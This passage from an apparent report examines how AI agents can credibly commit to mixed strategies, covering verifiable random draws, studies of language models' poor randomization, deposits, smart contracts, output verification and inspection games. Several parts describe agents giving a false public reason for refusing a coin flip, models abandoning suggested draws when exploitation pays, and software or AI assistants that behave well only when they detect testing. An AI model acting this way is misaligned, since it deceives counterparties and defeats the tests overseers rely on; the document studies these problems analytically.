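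If both sides know that the leader can add at most five percentage points, the leader can leave the same safety margin as it would for a follower that may misjudge the odds by that much. It then promises to play U just under 45% of the time and averages about 2.45, which keeps nine tenths of the gain from mixing over committing to D. If the leader could choose from 24 outcomes every time, it would have to promise U less than 3% of the time, and honest play would earn it only about 2.03.

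A small bias matters only when the promised odds are close to the point where the follower would change its response. The supplier in the earlier example delivers in full as long as the buyer checks more than a quarter of deliveries. If the buyer promises 50% and secretly achieves 45%, the supplier's expected payoff from a short delivery rises from −10 to −8, and it still delivers in full. If the buyer promises 28% and achieves 23%, that payoff rises to +0.8, and a short delivery becomes profitable.

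When the draw also depends on the leader's VRF key, only the leader can profit from steering *R*, because nobody else can compute which action each value of *R* would produce. A follower should therefore be most wary of the RANDAO when the leader is a large validator or could bribe one. Predicting *R* can be just as harmful as steering it. A leader that learned *R* from 11 colluding drand nodes before registering its key could generate keys until it found one that produced the action it wanted.

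### Public values and hidden draws

If the leader's action depends only on the beacon's value, the follower can work out the action as soon as the value appears, even if the beacon is perfect. The leader then does no better than if it had tossed a coin in public. For the same reason, NIST warns against using its beacon's values as secret keys.

A beacon value is enough on its own when both players are meant to know the draw, or when the follower has already moved. But the players must name the round beforehand. If the beacon publishes a new value every three seconds, a leader who can pick any round from the past minute has 20 draws to choose from. The players should also leave a gap between the follower's last chance to move and the chosen round, in case somebody sees the value early.

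If the leader has to act on a draw that the follower must not yet know, the leader needs to combine the beacon value with a secret key, as the VRF protocol does. drand can then help with the reveal. Its newer network signs only the round number, so anyone can encrypt a message that becomes readable when a chosen future round appears. The leader could encrypt its proof this way before the follower moves, and the proof would become readable after both had acted, even if the leader had stopped responding. The follower cannot check in advance that the encrypted message contains a valid proof, but the players can agree to treat an invalid one as a breach.

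## Whether AI agents carry out the draw they committed to

A leader can prove afterwards which action its draw selected, but it still has to take that action. Most AI agents that trade or negotiate run on language models. In experiments, these models are mostly bad at choosing randomly, even though they write text by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. Giving them a simple tool helps a great deal.

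To play a mixed strategy unaided, an agent has to choose suitable odds, produce a draw with those odds, and act on the draw. A leader that has committed to a mixed strategy has already announced the odds, and the VRF protocol supplies the draw, so the leader only has to act on it. An agent that cannot randomize on its own may therefore still be a reliable leader.

### Six models play matching pennies

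*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested the choice of odds separately from the draw. It used three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three without (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each model played both roles in a lopsided version of matching pennies, with *k* set to 2, 4 or 8. Row's prize comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
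|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability *r*, Column expects 2 − *r* from Left and 1 + *r* from Right. These are equal when *r* is one half, whatever *k* is. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row expects *kq* + 1 − *q* from Top and 2 − *q* from Bottom, which are equal when *q* is 1/*k*. In equilibrium, a bigger prize for Row therefore leaves Row's odds unchanged and makes Column play Left less often.

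The models didn't play this way. With *k* at 8, all six chose Top at least 95% of the time when they could reason but had no random-number tool. People make the same mistake. In a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of the subjects chose Top in an equivalent game. A Column player who expects Top can always play Right and get 2, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium.

Many of the models could work out the right odds. In the sample of reasoning that Foster read, all 28 replies from Gemma and Qwen derived the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Average frequencies can hide this behaviour. When *k* was 2, Gemma as Row chose each action half the time overall, but only because it picked the first option listed in all 1,440 replies and Foster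 varied the order.

In a separate task with no opponent or prizes, the prompt told the model to choose one of two letters with a stated probability between 1% and 99%. When the odds were unequal, reasoning models chose the less likely letter in only 52 of 14,400 replies, whereas following the stated probabilities would have produced about 2,500. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

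Foster also had the models make ten choices in a row while seeing their own earlier ones. At even odds, five of the six models switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time, whereas independent draws would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter; independent draws would produce that split in about 12. At a probability of one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, as if filling a quota. A follower that saw the earlier choices could often predict the next one.

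### What a random-number tool repairs

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether to call it and how to use the number. The errors in the table are average distances from the stated probabilities, in percentage points. The last two columns show how far an opponent could exceed the equilibrium payoff by studying half of a model's replies and playing against the other half.

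| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Game decisions using the tool, *k* = 8 | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 2% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 56% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
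| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 93% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

When the odds were stated, the tool solved the problem almost completely. Even a perfect randomiser would show an average error of about 2.5 points in the samples from Haiku, Luna and Gemini, and about 1.3 points in the larger samples from the other three.

In the game, an opponent could still exploit four of the six models. Gemma, Gemini and Qwen often declined to use the tool when Row's prize was large. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when *k* was 2, but in only 2% when *k* was 8. Nemotron usually called the tool but applied the wrong odds. As Column, it played Left 31% of the time when *k* was 8, instead of 12.5%. An opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Luna, this is only weak evidence that an opponent can't exploit it, because its estimate is close to Qwen's and comes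 from a smaller sample.

These results are encouraging for mixed commitments, where the odds are fixed in advance, but the models did not always use the drawn number in the same way. When told to choose J with probability π, a model usually chose J if the number was below π, but sometimes chose J if it was at least 1 − π. Both rules produce the right odds. At even odds, though, they require opposite actions for every number, so any action fits one of them. Gemma used the second rule in 201 of 480 decisions at even odds. A follower couldn't distinguish this from ignoring the draw, so the leader has to publish its rule beforehand.

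### How far other studies agree

Several earlier studies found the same preference for the likelier action. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability, making 100 separate requests at each setting. When the probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Five models also received a gene-matching problem whose best policy was to answer A 40% of the time. All five worked out the 40% but almost never answered A. When a prompt asked for two answers, the second tended to compensate for the first, much like the quotas in Foster's sequences.

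*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 samples for each. When each sample came from a separate request, ten of the models failed all 15 tests. When a model wrote all 1,000 samples in one reply, the median model passed one of the 15. In the simplest test, which asked for a 1 with probability 70%, seven models missed by 29 to 32 percentage points on separate requests, about the error a model would make by answering 1 every time.

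*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit a model that fails to randomize evenly. In a security test, models were told to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. An attacker that knows a model's habits would attack the server the model inspects least. The attacker would succeed 75% of the time if the model chose evenly, but 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

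Gu and colleagues, like Foster, found that capable models can turn a supplied random number into a choice with the right odds. Models were less reliable when they wrote their own code to draw the number. The Gemini models' code ran in a fresh environment each time, apparently with the same starting seed, so it kept producing the same values. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock fixed this for those that complied. A VRF draw avoids the problem because its input changes every round.

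Part of the bias seems to come from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 at rock-paper-scissors. The opponent could see the model's probabilities before each move, and perfect play would break even. Per hundred games, the larger base model had 15 more losses than wins, and Meta's instruction-tuned version had 50 more losses than wins. This comparison covers only one model family, from 2024, but Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a gap in the same direction in every family they could compare.

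A better prompt can remove much of the bias without any tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and then calculate their choice from it, for instance by adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. The characters are biased, but the biases largely cancel out in the sum. For uneven choices between two options, the method reduced the measured distance from the target distribution by 85% to 98% in five models. It helps an agent stay unpredictable, but it doesn't protect the follower against grinding, because the model writes the string itself.

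None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and most of the models were small or old. A stronger model might call a tool or invent the string method without being prompted. But larger models have not reliably done better so far. West and Potts found that the larger Llama models were further from uniform than the smaller ones when picking a single number, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Flash at guarding servers. Results for unaided models are therefore a poor guide to what the best agents can do, but they still support giving any agent an outside source of randomness.

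### When the draw is unwelcome

Foster's task gave the models no incentive to deviate from the stated odds, whereas Conitzer's leader gains 1 by playing U when the draw comes up D. There is less evidence on how language models behave when they have such an incentive.

In *Trilemma* (2026), agents representing several colleagues negotiate over who takes which piece of work, and some have confidential reasons to avoid a particular pairing. Messages in 11 of 80 runs of one experiment mentioned a coin flip or drawing lots, and the agents refused a draw more often than they accepted one. One agent called the proposed draw "a do-over of a closed call", but in its private reasoning it refused because the draw carried a 50% chance of the pairing it had to prevent. These agents refused before anyone tossed a coin, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have honoured a result they disliked.

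Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, privately gave each model a random suggestion before every move in a game where choosing at random is an equilibrium strategy. After a hint about this strategy, the stronger models often followed the suggestions against each other. Against weak, predictable opponents, they ignored the suggestions and exploited the pattern. This was sensible, because they hadn't promised to follow the suggestions, but it suggests that a model able to follow a draw may stop when it can do better by choosing its own move. The study was small, with ten tournaments per pair of models.

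### The deposit that removes the temptation

A proof exposes a breach but does not prevent it, so the leader also needs to face a penalty. Suppose the leader locks up a deposit *F*, measured in the same units as its payoffs, and forfeits the deposit if the follower shows that the leader did not carry out the draw.

The leader gains 1 by disobeying a draw of D, so any deposit above 1 makes obedience the better choice if the follower catches every breach. If the follower catches a breach with probability *c*, a leader that disobeys expects to lose *cF* from a deposit of *F*, so *F* has to be more than 1/*c*. The deposit has to be more than 2 if the follower catches half of all breaches, and more than 10 if it catches one in ten.

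The VRF proof settles what the instruction was, so *c* depends on how well the follower can see the act. A camera over the crates will miss some breaches and may also report some that never happened. If an honest leader loses its deposit by mistake with probability *f*, the condition becomes

(*c* − *f*)*F* > 1.

With *c* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.05, the deposit has to be just under 1.2, and an honest leader loses about 0.06 per round to false alarms. With *c* at 0.3 and *f* at 0.1, the deposit has to be more than 5, and the honest leader loses at least 0.5 per round, a third of the 1.5 it gains from the mixed commitment.

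Delay also increases the deposit needed. If the leader publishes its proofs only once every 100 rounds, it can ignore every D in the batch, typically about 50, and lose only one deposit, so that deposit has to cover the whole batch. It also has to cover anything the leader gains elsewhere. If playing U would win the leader another 5 in a separate deal, which the follower may not know about, a deposit of 1 will not deter it. The forfeited money should go to a third party or to nobody, because a follower that collects it has a reason to stage false alarms.

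All this assumes that the agent weighs the loss when it decides. Foster's models responded strongly to their own prizes, even though these were imaginary. A deposit described in the prompt would therefore probably influence them, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Letting a smart contract act

A smart contract can sometimes carry out the act as well as hold the deposit. If U and D are two different payments, the leader can put the money and the rule in the contract before the follower moves. After the follower moves, the leader submits its VRF proof, and the contract checks the proof and makes the payment the draw requires. A blockchain that enforces promises this way is called a decentralised commitment device, because the parties don't depend on a court or a single operator.

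The contract cannot hold the draw while the follower is still deciding, since anyone can read what is stored on an ordinary public blockchain. The leader therefore has to submit the proof later, and it could stay silent after drawing D. To prevent this, the contract carries out D by default if no proof arrives by the deadline. A leader that drew D then gains nothing by withholding the proof, and one that drew U has an incentive to submit it.

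Such a contract controls only the assets inside it. If it buys something on the leader's behalf, the leader may be able to sell the same thing elsewhere and cancel the effect. Some contracts also let the owner replace the code, so the follower has to check that this one does not. The participants who assemble blocks decide which transactions go in and in what order, so a leader that bribed enough of them could delay the follower's move until after the deadline.

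### Sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement containing the program's digest, a step called attestation. The follower checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the digest with the digest of the program both sides agreed on.

The leader could put its VRF key inside such a program. The program would compute each draw and sign the order for U or D with a second key that exists nowhere else. If the recipient accepts only orders with that signature, the leader cannot substitute a different order. Unlike a public smart contract, the program can act on a draw while keeping it secret.

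The follower has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, and a leader that owns the machine has the time and physical access to try. The leader can also restart the machine until it gets a draw it likes, so the program should compute its draw from a fixed key and a beacon value, as in the VRF protocol, instead of picking a new random number at each start.

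### Checking that the model produced the output

The follower might instead want proof that a particular language model, with known weights, chose the action. Repeating the calculation is harder than it sounds, because different chips and software round numbers slightly differently. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check that tolerates these differences. It relies on a common way of sampling tokens:

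1. The model gives every possible next token a score.
2. The software adds random noise to each score, computed from a seed.
3. It outputs the token with the highest total.

Someone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat these steps and check whether the same tokens have the highest totals. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token differed, the checker measured how far the reported token's total fell below the highest one. A few hundred tokens were usually enough to detect a wrong seed or a heavily compressed version of the model.

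However, a mixed commitment may depend on a single token, such as the letter U or D. Karvonen and colleagues note that one token is usually too little evidence for a reliable verdict. A leader that swapped one answer when the two totals were close could blame the change on rounding. The checker also needs a trusted copy of the model, which companies with secret weights won't give to a trading partner. The leader must not choose the seed, or adjust the prompt after learning the seed, since either would allow grinding.

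Even a perfect check of this kind would show only that the model ran as described. A model that chooses U nearly every time when told to mix evenly would still pass. The prompt should therefore include the result of a verified random draw, so that the model only has to follow an instruction rather than randomise.

A zero-knowledge proof could keep the weights secret and remove the need for a trusted copy, but generating one takes too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove the computation of one token by a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days.

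Keeping the language model out of the final step is much easier. The model can negotiate and help choose the odds, while a few lines of ordinary code read the draw and send the order. The follower then needs assurance about that code and the key that authorises orders. Foster similarly advises people who delegate decisions to prescribe the odds where the right ones are known, and to supply the random-number device. The arrangement fails if the model can take the same action another way, such as through a second account or a human colleague who follows its instructions.

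### Who is bound

A promise that binds only the agent, and not the company that owns it, gives the supplier little assurance, even if the agent is sincere. Suppose the buyer's agent promises to check half of all deliveries, and the company then retrains it to check fewer. If the agent had published a digest of its weights, the supplier could see that the weights had changed, but the old version's intentions would not bind the new one. The company could also switch the agent off and assign another to the account.

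The commitment should instead bind the company that owns the agents. If the company puts up its own money and registers the VRF key in its own name, it loses the deposit whichever agent breaks the rule. This also gives the company a reason to test each new version before deploying it.

Copies of an agent that hold the same VRF key compute the same draw from the same input, so running a thousand of them gives the owner no extra tries. Two copies could still send conflicting orders, which the agreement has to define as a breach. Each copy is also another place from which someone could steal the key and learn the draws early, so the key is safer in separate hardware than among the agent's files.

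Unrelated owners may also use the same model. Foster compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, treating each reply as a separate agent. Without the tool, two Haiku agents playing Row chose the same action at least 90% of the time, so an opponent could test its own copy to predict what another owner's agent would probably do. With the tool, they chose the same action about half the time. Drawing actions from each owner's secret key would also stop an opponent from using a copy to predict the next action.

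An owner can still try to escape by moving its business to a new subsidiary with a new key and no deposit. The supplier can refuse to deal with a key that has no deposit, and the contract can hold the original deposit until the buyer has proved its last draw and the supplier has had time to check the last act.

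## When the other side can inspect the odds

A leader that is a computer program can let the follower read its code or run a copy to see the odds for itself. But inspection takes effort, and the follower has to decide whether it is worth it. That decision can undo the commitment even when inspection takes little effort and is perfectly accurate.

### Learning the draw or only the odds

In their 2024 paper on unpredictable randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues study a game between Alice and Bob. Bob sends a robot to act for him, which makes him the leader. Alice can pay a fixed fee *c* to simulate the robot before she chooses her action. She learns which action the robot will take if the simulation is pure-strategy, but only the probability of each action if it is mixed-strategy.

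Write σ(*s*) for the probability that the robot plays *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for Alice's payoff when she plays *a*. If she gives her best response to whatever she learns, her expected payoff is:

- Σ σ(*s*) max *u*(*a*, *s*) − *c* with pure-strategy simulation, because she picks the best *a* for each draw;
- max Σ σ(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) − *c* with mixed-strategy simulation, because she has to pick one *a* for all the draws.

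Alice can always beat the evenly mixing rock-paper-scissors robot described earlier with pure-strategy simulation, while mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help her. Now suppose Bob has three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, and he sends one at random. His overall odds are the same, but either kind of simulation now reveals the action, because Bob made his random choice before Alice looked.

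An agent that draws its actions with a verifiable random function can therefore decide how much an inspector learns. If it shows its code but withholds its secret key, the inspector learns the odds. If it also reveals the key, the inspector can compute each draw as soon as the public inputs are known.

### The trust game

Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000, which it can use to make a profit of $40,000. If Alice trusts it, the robot can cooperate and split the profit, or defect and keep her money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

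| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, Bob does better by defecting whenever Alice trusts him, so she walks out and both get 0. If Bob could visibly bind the robot to cooperate, each would get 20.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analysed pure-strategy simulation in games of this type. Suppose the fee is 2. Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because Bob would then always cooperate and she could save the fee by trusting blindly. But if she always trusted blindly, Bob would defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, both therefore randomise:

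- Bob sends a robot that defects 2% of the time. Simulation saves Alice 100 whenever the robot would have defected, so at 2% it is worth exactly its fee.
- Alice simulates 80% of the time and trusts blindly otherwise. A defecting robot then earns Bob 100 in one case out of five, an average of 20, which is what he gets by cooperating.

Alice's expected payoff is 17.6 and Bob's is 20. A lower fee leads Bob to defect less often. With a fee of 0.1, he would defect one time in a thousand. Alice would still simulate 80% of the time, since that probability depends only on Bob's payoffs. Alice gains from this equilibrium as long as the fee is below about 16.7.

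The 2023 paper proves a general version of this result for generalised trust games, which it defines as games where the simulated player's best pure commitment makes both players better off than any Nash equilibrium does. If the fee for simulation is low enough, every such game, apart from certain games with ties, has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it. The players may still fail to reach that equilibrium. In the loan game with a fee of 2, for example, there are also equilibria in which Alice walks out without simulating Bob and Bob defects at least 90% of the time.

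### How a small fee destroys trust

Now suppose Alice can learn only the odds. If the robot cooperates with probability *r*, trusting it gives her 20*r* − 100(1 − *r*) on average, or 120*r* − 100. This is zero when *r* is five sixths, or about 83.3%.

If inspection is free and Alice always looks, Bob will choose exactly that rate. Alice is then indifferent, and if she breaks the tie in his favour, she expects 0 and Bob expects 33.3. Compared with a binding promise to cooperate, Bob gains 13.3 and Alice loses her entire 20.

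With a fee of 2, Alice would need a robot that cooperates at least 85% of the time to recover it. But Bob has no reason to send one. Alice can't get the fee back once she has paid it, so she will still trust a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time. Whether she looks or trusts blindly, Bob earns more from that robot than from one that cooperates more often. So if she pays to look, she expects 0 from the deal and loses the fee.

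Alice does better by not looking. But if she never looks, Bob sends a robot that always defects, and she walks out. Any inspection fee above zero has this effect. Both players end up no better off than if Alice had never been able to inspect, as in the games that Morgan and Vardy (2013) studied in *The Fragility of Commitment*.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation fails in the same way whenever the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own. Their theorem assumes that the robot never picks a reply when another would be better for both players. No equilibrium with simulation can then improve on the original game for both. The proof shows how Bob can leave Alice with nothing to gain:

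1. He picks the move he wants Alice to make.
2. He programs the robot to reply to every other move in the way that is best for him and worst for her.
3. He makes its reply to the chosen move less generous, by mixing in harsher actions, until Alice expects only what she could guarantee herself without any information.

If Alice simulates this robot, she gets at most that guaranteed amount minus the fee, so she never simulates. The theorem covers the loan game because the robot's action matters only after Alice has trusted it.

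### Partial trust

Alice can escape this trap if she has a safer way to trust Bob and the robot can't tell which one she chose. In the paper's example, she secretly registers the business in a country with higher taxes but more secure banks. This halves the profit for both sides but reduces what the robot can steal to 25.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
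| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Partial trust gives Alice 35*r* − 25, which exceeds her payoff from full trust until *r* reaches 75/85, or 88.2% (Kovařík and colleagues print 88.3%). To get full trust from Alice when she inspects, Bob must cooperate at least this often. At 88.2%, Alice expects 5.9 from either kind of trust, which she can put toward the inspection.

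With a fee of 2, the paper's formulas give an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates 31% of the time, trusting fully if she finds the first robot and walking out if she finds the second. Otherwise she trusts partially without simulating. Alice's expected payoff is about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2.

The next table compares the best outcomes in the two games, again with Alice's payoff first.

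| What Alice can learn | Fee | Without partial trust | With partial trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The odds | None | 0, 33.3 | 5.9, 29.4 |
| The odds | 2 | 0, 0 | 3.4, 17.2 |
| The draw | 2 | 17.6, 20 | 17.6, 20 |

Learning the odds is still much less useful to Alice than learning the draw, and it is worth nothing to her once the fee exceeds about 4.8.

The safer option also needs a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust has. The secure bank offers 10 against 25, compared with 20 against 100. Lending half as much would offer 10 against 50, the same ratio as full trust. Bob could then lower the cooperation rate to 83.3% again, and Alice would have nothing left to pay the fee. The general theorem also requires that Bob gain enough from full trust to prefer earning it to settling for partial trust.

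This depends on the robot being unable to recognise partial trust. If it could, Bob would program it to defect every time Alice chose that option. Alice would then lose 25 by choosing it, her only real alternative would be to walk out, and the negative theorem would apply.

### Trust combined with coordination

Mixed-strategy simulation can also help when the players have to agree on a project before trust becomes an issue. Another of the paper's examples has two projects, and a player who joins one alone gets nothing. Opting out at the start is worth 1. If Alice and the robot, Bob, join the same project, they play a trust game in which mutual cooperation gives each of them 20 and a betrayal gives Alice −99 and Bob 40. If Alice walks out at that stage, Bob gets −99, while Alice gets 10 in one project and 9 in the other.

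Without simulation, Bob's robot would defect in either project, so Alice would walk out. Both players therefore prefer to opt out at the start, and each gets a payoff of 1.

With simulation, Bob can again offer odds that barely persuade Alice to trust his robot. But once she has joined a project, she can secure 9 or 10 by walking out, depending on the project, so he has to leave her at least that much. She prefers the project that gives her 10. Bob slightly prefers the one that gives her 9, where his robot has to cooperate only 90.8% of the time to earn her trust, rather than 91.6%.

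In equilibrium, Bob usually sends the robot to Alice's project but sometimes to his own (22% of the time with a fee of 2). Alice either looks first to see where the robot is going or joins her own project without looking. At that fee, Alice expects about 7.8 and Bob about 21.7, both far better than opting out. Bob is willing to mix only if Alice looks about 99% of the time. In the paper's worked example she looks about half the time, which would make Bob avoid his own project, but the equilibrium still exists once this figure is corrected.

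Kovařík and colleagues point out that this equilibrium is less stable than the one with partial trust. If Bob chose his own project a little too often, Alice would start looking every time. Bob would respond by always choosing his own project, so Alice would have no reason to look, and both would end up opting out.

### Secrets, and harm from looking

Pure-strategy simulation can prevent a deal that depends on a secret. In an example from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice and Bob can start a business that earns each of them 100, after which Bob protects his share with a random four-letter password. Alice could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess sends her to prison. But if she can easily simulate Bob's choice, she will learn the password and take his money. Bob foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

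Mixed-strategy simulation would tell her only that Bob picks his password at random, not which one he picks. The 2024 paper uses this difference to prove that learning the odds can help both players in games where learning the draw cannot. Its proof adds a password to the partial-trust game and lets Bob refuse to play. An AI agent with a signing key or a customer's data may likewise be willing to reveal its odds but not everything it will do.

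Simulation can also hurt the player who does the looking. The 2023 paper gives this example, with Alice choosing the row:

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, L is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so she plays D and gets 2. If Bob knows that Alice will simulate him and respond, he plays R instead, and her best response is U, which gives her only 1. Free simulation makes this second outcome an equilibrium, and if someone paid Alice to simulate, it would be the only equilibrium. In zero-sum games, by contrast, the ability to simulate never hurts the player who has it.

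### How far the assumptions hold

The fee is fixed in the models, but Bob can affect it by making his code easier or harder to read. He could also offer to pay for the inspection. Kovařík and colleagues doubt this would make the effective cost zero, because Alice would be tempted to inspect carelessly and keep part of the money. A computer-checked proof of the odds might reduce the fee to a fraction of a cent. In the basic trust game, even that fee is too high if Alice decides each time whether to check.

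An automatic check would remove that decision. Suppose Alice puts the loan in a smart contract that releases it only to a robot with a proven cooperation rate of at least 95%. Bob then has to send such a robot to get the money. Alice expects 14, or 12 if the check costs 2, and Bob expects 24. The contract also binds Alice to reject a robot that cooperates 90% of the time, even though she would gain by trusting it. Both simulation papers exclude such threats by assuming that Alice always responds optimally to what she learns. The 2023 paper lists this assumption as a limitation, and it is the one most worth dropping when studying agents that can use smart contracts.

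The assumption that Alice breaks ties in Bob's favour matters less. If she walked out whenever she was indifferent, Bob could raise the cooperation rate from 83.3% to 83.4%. Alice would then strictly prefer to trust the robot, but would expect only 0.08, far too little to cover a fee of 2. Reliance on favourable tie-breaking is common, however. *Pure or Unstable* shows that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a pure strategy or a mixture to which the follower has another best response that hurts the leader.

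Perfect reading of the odds is a stronger assumption. If Alice can only run the robot and count what it does, a robot that cooperates exactly 83.3% of the time will appear to fall short in about half of all tests. The safety margin that Muthukumar and Sahai recommend would also give Alice something to pay the fee with, but it doesn't clearly make the deal work. If she were sure that Bob always left a margin, she could save the fee by trusting him without inspecting the robot, or dismiss a bad result as chance, as in Bagwell's argument about noisy observation.

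Alice also has to be sure that the robot she tests is the one she will deal with. Bob could show her false code or change the program later. The digests and sealed hardware described earlier can reveal a switch, but they don't stop a program from detecting that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from ordinary products. Software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, but began to reject them after a firmware update with a built-in delay of several months.

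If an AI coding assistant misbehaves independently in 1% of tasks, it has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 1,000 safety tests. If it can recognise the tests and behave well only during them, it will always pass. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) therefore models tests that an agent cannot distinguish from real use. In that model, the chance of missing an agent that sometimes misbehaves shrinks exponentially with the number of tests. Alice's own tests must also be indistinguishable from real use, which gets harder to achieve as agents become better at working out their situation.

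### Deciding whether inspection will help

No simple rule determines whether mixed-strategy simulation will improve a given game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard, so a fast method for answering it in every case would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. The result holds whether "improve" means helping both players, helping either one, or raising their total payoff.

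The proof starts with a known hard problem about networks whose points fall into two groups. The task is to decide whether one can pick *k* points from each group so that each chosen point is linked to all the chosen points in the other group. The proof turns the network into a game that has an equilibrium worth 1 to each player only if such a selection exists. It then adds two trust games in which simulation always lets Bob get 1 and Alice get 1 minus the fee. Simulation therefore adds something new only if the good equilibrium was not already there, and finding that out means solving the network problem.

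A closely related question about pure-strategy simulation is also hard in general. But if the payoffs contain no coincidences and the fee is low enough, the 2023 paper shows how to find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

With mixed-strategy simulation, Bob has infinitely many robots to choose from, but only a finite number matter. In the partial-trust game there are three: one that cooperates 88.2% of the time, just enough to earn full trust; one that cooperates 71.4% of the time, just enough for partial trust; and one that always defects. The number of robots to consider can grow exponentially with the number of actions, but for two agents with a handful of options each, a computer can check them all before either side runs an inspection.

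## Inspection games: announcing the odds and hiding the schedule

In the loan game, Alice had to decide whether inspecting Bob's robot was worth the fee, whereas in an inspection game, inspecting is itself the action a player may commit to. An inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, follows a rule it would gain by breaking. Game theorists began studying these games in the 1960s to plan checks on a nuclear test ban, as Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) recount in *Inspection games in arms control*.

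The buyer and supplier from the first section play a simple inspection game. A short delivery still brings the supplier 10 if the buyer doesn't check it and −30 if the buyer does. Suppose a check costs the buyer 2, an undetected short delivery costs the buyer 10, and a detected one costs the buyer 4, including the check. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first.

| | Supplier delivers in full | Supplier delivers short |
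|---|---|---|
| Buyer checks | −2, 0 | −4, −30 |
| Buyer does not check | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |

If the supplier always delivered in full, the buyer would stop checking to save the cost of 2. The supplier would then deliver short, and the buyer would start checking again. In the only equilibrium, the buyer checks a quarter of deliveries and the supplier delivers short a quarter of the time. When the supplier delivers short that often, checking and not checking both cost the buyer 2.5 on average. If the supplier delivered short any less often, the buyer would do better not to check.

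Heavier fines don't reduce the cheating. If the supplier lost 90 instead of 30 when caught, the buyer would check only a tenth of deliveries. The supplier would still deliver short a quarter of the time, because that rate depends only on the buyer's payoffs. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same result for an AI model that solves tasks and an auditor that checks its work.

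### Maschler's result

In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce its mixed strategy in advance. The inspector is the natural leader because the inspectee has already promised to obey and so cannot openly threaten to break its word.

If the buyer commits to checking a quarter of deliveries, the same share as before, the supplier expects a payoff of 0 whether it delivers in full or short, so it is willing to deliver in full. At 26%, it strictly prefers full delivery. The buyer's average cost falls from 2.5 to about 0.5, while the supplier's expected payoff stays at 0.

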